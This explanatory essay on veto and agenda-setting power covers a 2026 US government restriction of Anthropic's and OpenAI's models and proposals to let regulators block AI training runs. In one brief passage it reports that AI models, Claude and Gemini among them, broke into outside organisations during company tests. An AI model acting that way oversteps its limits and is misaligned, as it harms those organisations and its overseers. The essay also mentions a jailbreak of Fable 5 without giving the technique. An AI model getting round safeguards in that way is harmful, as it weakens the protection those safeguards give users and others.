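When an oversight body publishes a standard, it defines the set of options and the developer picks one. The roles are reversed when the developer offers a menu. In Matthews's model, the developer in effect offers 0.6 and 1, and the body chooses between them by what it says.

Kartik and colleagues show that the developer can often do better by offering a range, from some minimum up to its own ideal point, than by making a single offer. Under the conditions they give, the body also does at least as well, whatever its ideal point. A lower minimum wins over some cautious bodies that would otherwise refuse. If the developer offers only 0.6, replacing it with 0.5 also lowers the release for more relaxed bodies that would have accepted 0.6. With a range, those bodies can still choose 0.6 or 0.7, so the developer loses less by lowering the minimum and is willing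 to lower it further.

The developer offers a wider range of options if it is more afraid of a refusal, and a narrower one if it thinks the oversight body probably shares its views. Delegation usually works the other way, since a manager gives an expert more freedom when their aims are closer. If a government appoints someone known to be friendly to the industry as head of the oversight body, developers may offer that person fewer options.

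Kartik and colleagues see the same logic in the funding of the Iraq war. In 2007, Congress passed a bill with an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing American troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress, which lacked the votes to override him, replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that left him much more discretion.

With a menu, the developer still decides which options to offer. Kartik and colleagues compare the proposer to a salesperson whose customers can't buy a product they never see. Similarly, an oversight body can't choose a safer version of a model if the developer hasn't built one. A published standard of 0.3 puts pressure on the developer to build it.

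### Limits on one feature and limits on everything

A body that caps the release at 0.3 and sets no other conditions commands only the capped feature. It commands that feature because the developer wants to go higher and therefore always chooses 0.3. If the developer wanted only 0.2, the cap would have no effect.

Much ordinary regulation works this way. A government can limit exhaust fumes, but manufacturers still decide what cars to build and what to charge for them, so two companies under the same limit can sell very different products.

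Several conditions together can remove this freedom even if each looks modest. Suppose the developer's revenue is its price multiplied by the release level, and it needs at least 0.06 to cover its costs. If only the release level is capped, at 0.3, the developer can charge any price from 0.2 upwards. If only the price is capped, at 0.2, it can choose any release level from 0.3 upwards. With both caps, it can cover its costs only by releasing at exactly 0.3 and charging exactly 0.2, even though neither cap specifies a product.

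A developer's real choices are the options it can build and afford and would prefer to the default, not all the options that the rules formally allow. One check is whether different developers under the same conditions would still release noticeably different models. Another is whether the body wrote its conditions before or after it saw the proposal. A general standard has to suit many applicants, so it usually leaves each some choice, but conditions written for a single application can exclude alternatives until only the body's favourite is left.

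### Approval of an amended version

Conditional approval is consent given only if the proposer makes changes that the vetoer names. Its effect depends on whether the vetoer can approve the changed version itself. Suppose a developer applies for 1. If the vetoer can only refuse and say that it would have accepted 0.3, the developer can come back with 0.5 to test whether the vetoer was bluffing. If the law lets the vetoer approve the application at 0.3, the vetoer makes the final offer, and the developer has to choose between 0.3 and nothing.

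Miller calls such a power a constructive veto, because the vetoer can rewrite the proposal, and points out that it can hurt both sides. Suppose the developer needs at least 0.45 to cover its costs. If it expects the body to cut any application to 0.3, it never applies, although both sides would prefer 0.5 to no release. The body would do better if it could promise in advance not to cut below 0.45, so a published standard can be useful as a promise as well as a threat.

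*The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (Tsebelis, 1994) is the best-known account of a body that gains power over the text in this way. It examines a procedure that the European Community introduced in 1987. The Parliament could amend a proposed law at its second reading. If the European Commission endorsed the amendments, the Council of national governments could accept them by a qualified majority but could change them only unanimously.

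Suppose 0 is the existing law and 1 is the strict law the Parliament wants. Five governments have ideal points at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and four of them must agree to accept the Parliament's text. The Parliament can propose 0.8. Four governments prefer this to the existing law, and the government at 0.8 would block any amendment. If the Parliament proposed 0.9, all five governments would agree to reduce it. With only a right to reject, the Parliament would have to accept almost any improvement on the existing law. In 1989, the Parliament used the procedure to get stricter exhaust limits for small cars than the governments had agreed on.

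The power is conditional because it requires the Commission's support and a division among the governments. Peter Moser objected, in *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter: What Are the Conditions?* (1996), that the first condition undercuts much of Tsebelis's claim. The Commission also writes the original proposal, so it could propose the Parliament's version at the start if it likes that version and enough governments would accept it. The Parliament's amendment then matters mainly when something changes between the two readings, such as what the Commission or the governments want. This is a serious objection to the general claim, but it allows for cases like the exhaust limits, where the politics shifted while the law was under discussion.

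The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, gave the Parliament a full veto over many laws. But if talks between the Parliament and the Council failed, the Council could present its own text as a final offer. Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett argued that the Parliament had exchanged a conditional power to propose for a weaker power to refuse. The Parliament responded by adopting an internal rule that required a vote on rejecting any such text. In 1994, it rejected the Council's final offer on a law about telephone services. Simon Hix argues in *Constitutional Agenda-Setting Through Discretion in Rule Interpretation* (2002) that this stance helped persuade the governments to abolish the final offer in the Treaty of Amsterdam. The Parliament gave up some laws it might have preferred to the default, but it gained better rules for all later laws.

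### Latin American presidents

Tsebelis and Eduardo Alemán applied the idea to Latin America in *Presidential Conditional Agenda Setting in Latin America* (2005). Many presidents there can return a bill to Congress with amendments instead of signing or vetoing it. What happens next differs by country. Under Ecuador's 2008 constitution, a president who objects to part of a bill must supply an alternative text. The National Assembly can accept that text by a simple majority or insist on its own version by a two-thirds vote. If the Assembly does nothing for 30 days, the president's text becomes law. In Chile, if Congress neither accepts the president's wording of a clause nor musters two-thirds for its own, the clause drops out of the bill.

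The two-thirds rule limits what the president can get. Suppose the middle member of a congress wants 1, the president wants 0.3 and the default is 0. The member whose vote decides whether Congress can insist on its own version wants 0.7. With an ordinary veto, Congress passes 1, because the deciding member prefers 1 to 0 and would help override the president. With a power to amend, the president could change 1 to just over 0.4, which the deciding member slightly prefers to 1. Congress anticipates this and, as Miller shows, passes 0.7 instead. The president can't improve on that, because the deciding member already has what she wants.

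The power to amend has therefore moved the law from 1 to 0.7, which gives the president influence but not command. The president would get 0.3 if the deciding member wanted 0.3 or less, or if Congress couldn't insist at all. When Congress accepts the president's amendments, the president has written the disputed clauses and Congress the rest. This is formal agenda-setting, because the constitution gives the president the right to put a text before Congress.

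### Microsoft and Activision

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), could veto Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. It blocked the deal on 26 April 2023 because it feared Microsoft would come to dominate cloud gaming, in which players stream games over the internet. Microsoft had offered to license Activision's games to rival streaming services for ten years. The CMA considered this inadequate, partly because someone would have had to supervise the licences in a fast-changing market.

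In August, Microsoft submitted a different deal. It would still buy Activision, but the French company Ubisoft would get the cloud streaming rights to Activision's existing games and those released over the next 15 years, except in the European Economic Area. The CMA asked for further assurances that Microsoft would honour these terms, and cleared the purchase on 13 October.

Microsoft wrote the option that the CMA adopted, but the CMA had shaped it by explaining what was wrong with the first deal and what kind of remedy it distrusted. The European Commission reviewed the original deal and in May accepted ten-year licences, which were a promise about Microsoft's future behaviour. To satisfy the CMA, Microsoft sold rights to Ubisoft. This difference is good evidence that the CMA's stricter standard, and not just Microsoft's own plans, led to the sale.

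It is weaker evidence that the CMA got its ideal point. In April, the CMA had concluded that only a complete block would solve the problem. On 11 July, a US court refused to stop the purchase, which left the CMA as the main remaining obstacle. The CMA and Microsoft then agreed to pause their legal dispute while they discussed a new deal. Microsoft may have found a solution that fully met the CMA's concern, or the CMA may have settled for less than it wanted because it was isolated. The outcome alone can't show which. The same uncertainty surrounds the safeguards added to Claude Fable 5 in 2026. At most, the CMA had effective command over who owned the streaming rights. It had dropped its objection about games consoles in March, and Microsoft kept that part of the business.

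### How drug trials came to look alike

The basic power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is to keep a drug off the market. It doesn't invent drugs and rarely runs the trials that test them. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer's application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale. Manufacturers also had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug worked.

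Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that this power to refuse came to shape research. Companies planned their trials around what they expected the FDA to accept. The agency's 1963 rules set out three phases of testing, from small safety studies to large trials of effectiveness, and companies across the industry organised their research in these phases. Carpenter calls the ability to define the terms in which others think "conceptual power", and he attributes much of it to the FDA's reputation among doctors, scientists and the public.

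A company's scientists write the plan for each trial, but the FDA has largely set the pattern they follow. The agency's influence doesn't come only from its final veto, because it also has more direct power over trials. A company must submit its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial.

An alternative explanation is that companies and regulators both followed the science. British researchers published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, well before the American law changed, and many academic doctors wanted better trials. Companies might have adopted some of these methods without the FDA. But a good trial is expensive and may show that a drug doesn't work, so the whole industry probably wouldn't have adopted these methods if it could have sold drugs without them.

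Published standards also protect the companies. A manufacturer that has spent years on a trial is in a weak position if the FDA asks for a different one. Since 1997, a company has been able to ask the agency to agree in writing to a trial's design before the trial begins. The agency can later depart from the agreement only in limited circumstances, such as when an important new scientific question about safety or effectiveness arises. The agreement protects the company's investment and gives the FDA a say in the design while it is still easy to change.

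The FDA comes close to commanding how a company proves that a drug works, but it leaves many other decisions to others. It doesn't set drug prices, and companies choose which diseases to work on and which drugs to develop. Once a drug is on sale, doctors can generally prescribe it for uses the agency never approved.

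## The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, including Fable 5, three days after their release. The United States had no licensing law for AI models, so the department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Unlike a drug company, which can read the FDA's rules before it starts a trial, Anthropic had no comparable rules to consult. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to.

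### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. On the release scale, Fable 5 was close to 1 and Mythos 5 was slightly above 0.

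Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said officials gave no details in the first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but didn't promise to withdraw the model.

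At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Bloomberg saw the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

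Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports that the model stopped working for him at 9:59 pm, a time he recorded with a script that kept contacting it.

Talks began the next day. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

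### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak only got past refusals within this safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. The company said it would work to reduce the false alarms.

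Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help them.
- It will promptly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

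Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions in a letter of 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. The conditions arose from a dispute over one jailbreak, but they also covered models Anthropic hadn't built yet.

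It isn't clear how much each change mattered, and the classifier alone might have been enough. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted on the day the restrictions were lifted that nobody had explained which changes or assurances persuaded officials.

### GPT-5.6 and its list of customers

The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, rather than ordering it to do so afterward. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traced the request to talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. She described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source cited by Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, said OpenAI and the administration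 both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners, saying it hoped for a broader release within weeks. It also objected publicly, saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, in the passage quoted by Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

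If Altman's description is right, the government had a much stronger power than a veto over the release as a whole. Suppose ten customers of equal size want a model, so each adds 0.1 to the release, and the oversight body wants 0.3. The first three customers bring the release closer to that level, and each further customer takes it further away. If the body can only accept or refuse a single list, the developer will list six customers, as in the setter model, which leaves the body indifferent between the list and no release. If the body instead decides on each customer separately, it will accept three and refuse the rest, so the release ends up at 0.3 even though the developer chose every name it submitted. If the body wanted 0.2 instead, it would accept only two.

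When the body decides on each customer separately, it has effective command over the number of customers, because the developer can no longer bundle the ones the body wants with the ones it doesn't. A developer could bundle them again by refusing to launch to fewer than six customers, but OpenAI launched to a small group. The body still couldn't add a customer that the developer hadn't proposed.

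In July, CNBC reported that this kind of control was becoming general practice. Its article, which appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One person said future releases to selected partners would require explicit government approval of those partners. Another said Gold Eagle, a new government programme that helps companies find and fix security flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

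A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's public statement on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It may be accurate in a narrow legal sense, since OpenAI received a request and the controls on Anthropic had ended. But when OpenAI was deciding whether to agree, its main rival had lost its best models two weeks earlier for declining a similar request.

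### What is on record and what is not

Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything publicly known was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with an interest in how others understood the dispute. Journalists have since seen Lutnick's letters and an official has testified to Congress, but several important claims still depend on one side's word, often Anthropic's.

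| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The letter of 12 June restricted access by foreigners and gave no specific reasons | Journalists saw the letter, and Anthropic described it the same way |
| Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 | Officials and their allies say so; a source close to Anthropic says it never refused to fix a problem |
| The jailbreak exposed no unusual abilities | Anthropic's own tests; administration officials told Fox Business the opposite |
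| The new classifier stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases | Anthropic |
| The government approved GPT-5.6 customers one by one | Altman's memo, as journalists reported it |
| Future partner lists will need government approval | An unnamed person who spoke to CNBC; the White House denies that it approves releases |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, gave the fullest official account in testimony to a House committee in July, reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Other departments hadn't formally reviewed it, and he said the rules didn't require them to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

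Anthropic says that researchers at this centre tested both its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to leave in place. The safeguards may have been strong but had one serious gap, or officials may have relied more on the National Security Agency, which had also looked at Amazon's findings. The centre may also have formed its opinion only after the order.

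The government's motive is also uncertain. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a single source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this suspicion with the company. If this was the main concern, a classifier for Fable 5 would have been an odd remedy.

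### How the order changed the bargaining

Lutnick's letter changed the default for Fable 5 from release to no release within hours, and from then on Anthropic needed the officials' agreement.

However, the letter didn't require a complete shutdown. Suppose a release to Americans only counts as 0.4. A company that could verify nationality would have kept 0.4 while it negotiated, but Anthropic had no such system, so it fell to 0. Developers therefore have a reason to build nationality checks even if they never expect to need a licence, because the checks would reduce the harm from a similar order.

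Delay hurt Anthropic, which had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to go public. Fortune (2026) called the controls an existential threat at a time when rivals were competing aggressively for its market. As in the model of bargaining over a dollar, Anthropic's losses from delay would have helped the government only because officials could make demands as well as refuse Anthropic's offers. If the two sides had made offers equally often, and Anthropic had lost four times as large a share of its potential gain as the government did with each day of delay, the government could have expected 80 percent of the benefit from an agreement.

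Nobody knows how much harm the restrictions did, but some of it fell on the government. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened American allies' cyber defences. This may be why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it was more dangerous. Infrastructure operators wanted it for defence, and the government could choose who received it. A simpler explanation is that officials can vet a short list of organisations faster than they can judge a product for the general public.

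The government probably also benefited from not giving specific reasons. Anthropic didn't know at first how much officials would tolerate, so it may have offered more than it needed to. But the two sides were soon meeting daily, so Anthropic must have learned a good deal about what would satisfy officials.

### Did the government get what it wanted?

The government has effective command only if the outcome matches its ideal point and changes when that point changes. Officials never published an ideal point, and their statements and actions suggest several possible aims.

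| Possible aim | Evidence for the aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the jailbreak, then return Fable 5 to general release | Statements by David Sacks, who co-leads the president's technology council | Achieved, if Anthropic's figure is right |
| Keep both models away from foreigners | Letter of 12 June | Achieved for less than three weeks |
| Choose who uses Mythos 5 | Letter of 26 June | Achieved |
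| Gain influence over future models | Letter of 30 June | Anthropic promised early access and cooperation |

The first aim has the best support. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible. The outcome matches that aim well, but this may be largely because Anthropic also wanted Fable 5 on general release. The two sides disagreed about how many security-related requests the model should refuse, and Anthropic moved toward the administration's position.

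In the setter model, a government that wanted a release of 0.3 would not have agreed to one close to 1. So officials probably wanted a wide release from the start, or came to want one after seeing the evidence. Otherwise, the shutdown must have become bad enough for them to accept a wider release than they wanted.

It is easier to judge whether the government could have had a different outcome for Mythos 5, because Lutnick could change the list of recipients at any time. If he had wanted a different list, he would have had one. It isn't known whether officials or Anthropic drafted the list. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 from 30 June, but it continued to "coordinate with the government" before giving more American and foreign partners access.

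In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior official said this was US policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic released its next version, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of US organisations and didn't give it to the British institute. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be consistent with the policy if the US government had tested it first.

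Anthropic has held back from giving Mythos models to more partners when officials asked, even though no formal veto was in force at the time. This is the best evidence that the government has effective command over at least one feature of a release, because Anthropic says it wants to expand access and would presumably do so whenever officials let it. But Anthropic also has its own reasons to be careful with a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and it restricted Mythos 5 before any official told it to, so the government isn't responsible for the whole restriction.

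The government has been less successful in demanding unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Before the export controls, Anthropic had insisted on limits to how the government could use them, and the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *License To Model* reported that the two sides were fighting over this in court. None of the published terms of the June agreement gave the government unrestricted use. Sacks denied that the export controls had anything to do with the dispute, so officials may never have tried to use them to win this demand. Still, the power to take a model off the market had not made Anthropic accept everything the government wanted.

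### A safety fix, an overreaction or a standing threat

Both sides have reasons to describe the episode as a negotiated safety fix. Officials learned of a weakness in Fable 5, and the model returned once Anthropic had dealt with it. A senior official quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort". This reading explains why Fable 5 came back quickly and why the classifier targets the reported technique. It explains less well why the agreement covers future models, unless Anthropic's first response worried officials more than the jailbreak itself. One official did tell Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged trust.

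On the first day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a "misunderstanding." Anthropic later tested older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says they could do everything the report had shown Fable 5 doing. If so, the suspension removed almost no danger, and the new classifier is mostly a burden on users. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes from the reversal that the government couldn't easily keep the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

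This interpretation is plausible about the danger, although it depends heavily on Anthropic's tests of its own product, but it fits the government's later behaviour less well. Officials who had privately recognised a mistake might have asked for commitments to save face, but they would have had little reason to keep threatening companies. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release, which a presidential order had set up in June.

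Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further in October. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called export controls an appropriate way to deal with companies that don't cooperate, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As an example, he said Anthropic came under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

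The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took these remarks as a warning. It argues that the government can punish an AI company without meeting any set threshold or publishing its reasons, and that the company has no way to appeal. A company that joins a voluntary agreement under such a threat may have little choice. Critics call this kind of government pressure jawboning. Cato fears that a future president could use the same power against a company whose models he considers biased or "too woke".

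Cato is right about the missing limits. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it made a similar complaint and asked for a transparent process set out in law. Cato may be too pessimistic about the courts. The June letter did cite specific export-control provisions, and the claim that letting somebody use a model counts as an export is novel, according to Mondaq. A company could challenge that claim, but if its model stayed offline, it would lose customers until the case ended.

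Even without legal limits, the government's leverage is limited because a long ban on a leading American model would push customers towards foreign ones. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, responded that bogging American companies down was "how you lose the AI race". The threat of a suspension is therefore most believable when officials ask for something small, such as a stricter filter or a delay for British testers, because the company gives up little by agreeing and officials would lose little by enforcing a short suspension.

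By mid-October, the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that even which models it covers is unclear. Developers who want to know what officials will accept have to ask, which gives officials a chance to shape the release before there is anything to veto.

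## Blocking training runs as well as releases

Anthropic and OpenAI had already built Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 when US officials stepped in, so the bargaining could only be about who would use the models and with what safeguards. A body that can also stop a training run can bargain while the developer is still deciding what to build.

Safety is a good reason to want the power to block training runs, because AI systems can do damage before anybody releases them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which models broke into outside organisations during a company's own tests. Claude got into three organisations and Google's Gemini into three companies. A veto over releases can't prevent accidents during a developer's own testing, but a veto over training also gives its holder much more control over the developer's decisions.

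### Refusing models and refusing stages

Suppose a developer designs a model in five stages, choosing the training data, the size of the run, the method for teaching the model how to behave, the tools the model can use and how staff will monitor it. With four options at each stage, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible models, and the oversight body wants one of them.

Suppose the body can refuse only finished models, and the developer must offer a different one each time. The developer may leave the body's favourite until last, so the body would have to reject 1,023 others to reach it. If the developer instead needs approval at each stage before going on to the next, the body has to refuse at most three options per stage, or 15 in all.

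With *n* stages and *k* options at each, the two maximums are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 and *n*(*k* − 1). With four options per stage, each extra stage roughly quadruples the first number but adds only three to the second.

| Stages | Possible models | Most rejections, finished models | Most rejections, stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 63 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 15 |
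| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 30 |

Rejecting a finished model also causes a longer delay than rejecting the plan for one stage. If a model takes three months to build, replacing 1,023 rejected models would take more than 250 years, whereas a developer could rewrite the plan for one stage in days.

A limited number of rejections also gives the body more control when it approves each stage rather than only finished models. Suppose the developer must build one of the 1,024 models, and the two sides rank them in exactly opposite order. By the rule from the five-option example, rejecting 15 finished models still leaves the developer with its 16th choice. If the body instead uses three of its 15 rejections at each stage, it gets its favourite, whichever model that is, and so has effective command.

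This result depends on several assumptions. As in the five-option example, the developer must offer a new option after each refusal. Approved stages must stay fixed, or the developer could get its monitoring plan approved and then change the data. The developer must also prefer continuing the project to dropping it. Finally, the body must know what it wants at each stage, which is hard when the stages interact. The right way to monitor a model may depend on which tools it will have, so the body needs an idea of what the whole model will be like before it approves the first part.

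### What the body can't know before the run

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that a developer often learns what a model can do only after building it. Before the run, the body is therefore choosing procedures and can only guess at the model they will produce. If it has an 80 percent chance at each stage of picking the option that serves its purpose, its chance of getting all five stages right is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent per stage, the chance is about 59 percent. The body may have its choices adopted at every stage and still end up with a model it didn't want.

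A veto over training runs and a veto over releases work better together than either does alone. The first covers training and internal use, and the second lets reviewers test the finished model, where they may find problems nobody foresaw.

The developer also knows more than the body about each stage, and it writes the options. It can offer four data plans that differ only trivially, or describe the one it likes least as unworkable. It can also submit all five stages as a single training plan, so that the body again faces 1,024 combinations. The body's advantage therefore depends on rules about what counts as a separate stage and a new option, and someone with technical knowledge has to enforce them.

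Outside evaluators working inside the company would help. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture for this purpose and promised them access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the commitment but thinks AI companies haven't fully kept it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't easily game.

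A developer will accept a lower release level after training than before it. Suppose it needs a release of 0.45 to cover its costs, 0.35 for training and 0.10 for running the model. Before training, it will turn down any deal below 0.45. Once it has spent the money on training, it is better off releasing at 0.3 than not at all. A body that waits for the finished model can therefore push the developer lower than one that bargains before the run. But a developer that expects this won't train the model, so the body may have to promise acceptable release terms when it approves the run, as with the power to amend applications.

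Nuclear regulation has a similar structure. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes American reactor licensing, in which a builder can get a construction permit and an operating licence separately, or a combined licence that gives some assurance about operation before construction starts. Giving such assurance would be much riskier for an AI regulator, because engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour far better than AI researchers can predict a new model's abilities.

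### Existing models stay in use

A developer whose training run is blocked keeps selling its existing models, so the block hurts it much less than the June order hurt Anthropic, which lost a product overnight. The developer can also keep improving those models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes in a passage quoted by Mint's *Explained* that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, has greatly increased what models can do without any improvement in the score that measures pretraining. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A veto over pretraining alone would miss these gains.

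The body may also dislike the outcome of refusing a run. If the new model would have replaced an older one that has weaker safeguards, the older one stays in service.

Existing models matter most when they help to build new ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much it would delay superintelligence to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. It uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days in this forecast, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible.

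### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law on the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

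Two of Amodei's principles would let the government block training as well as release. Under the testing principle, regulators could stop a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow clear procedures. Under the pacing principle, they could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set the thresholds and that Amodei proposed no values for them. He gave CAISSI, the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as an example of such an agency.

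An agency could use these two powers differently. A threshold published in advance works like an announced acceptance set, so developers know what they have to achieve and can choose how to achieve it. An "unacceptable risk" standard leaves more to the agency's judgement of each case, and a developer may learn what the agency means only through a series of refusals. Much of this difference would disappear if the agency could rewrite its thresholds after reading a training plan.

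Amodei considered limits on computing power but preferred thresholds, because they reward a developer for making its models safer. Johnson reports that he was open to both. A computing limit restricts one input and leaves the rest of the design to the developer. The threshold rule encourages better safety work but requires the agency to judge more, including when safety has kept up.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states are free to exceed "in most areas", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Several bodies might then be able to veto the same training run.

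The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with little or no human involvement. A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. According to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could "increase it substantially". The passage sets no upper limit on the increases. Work on security would be exempt.

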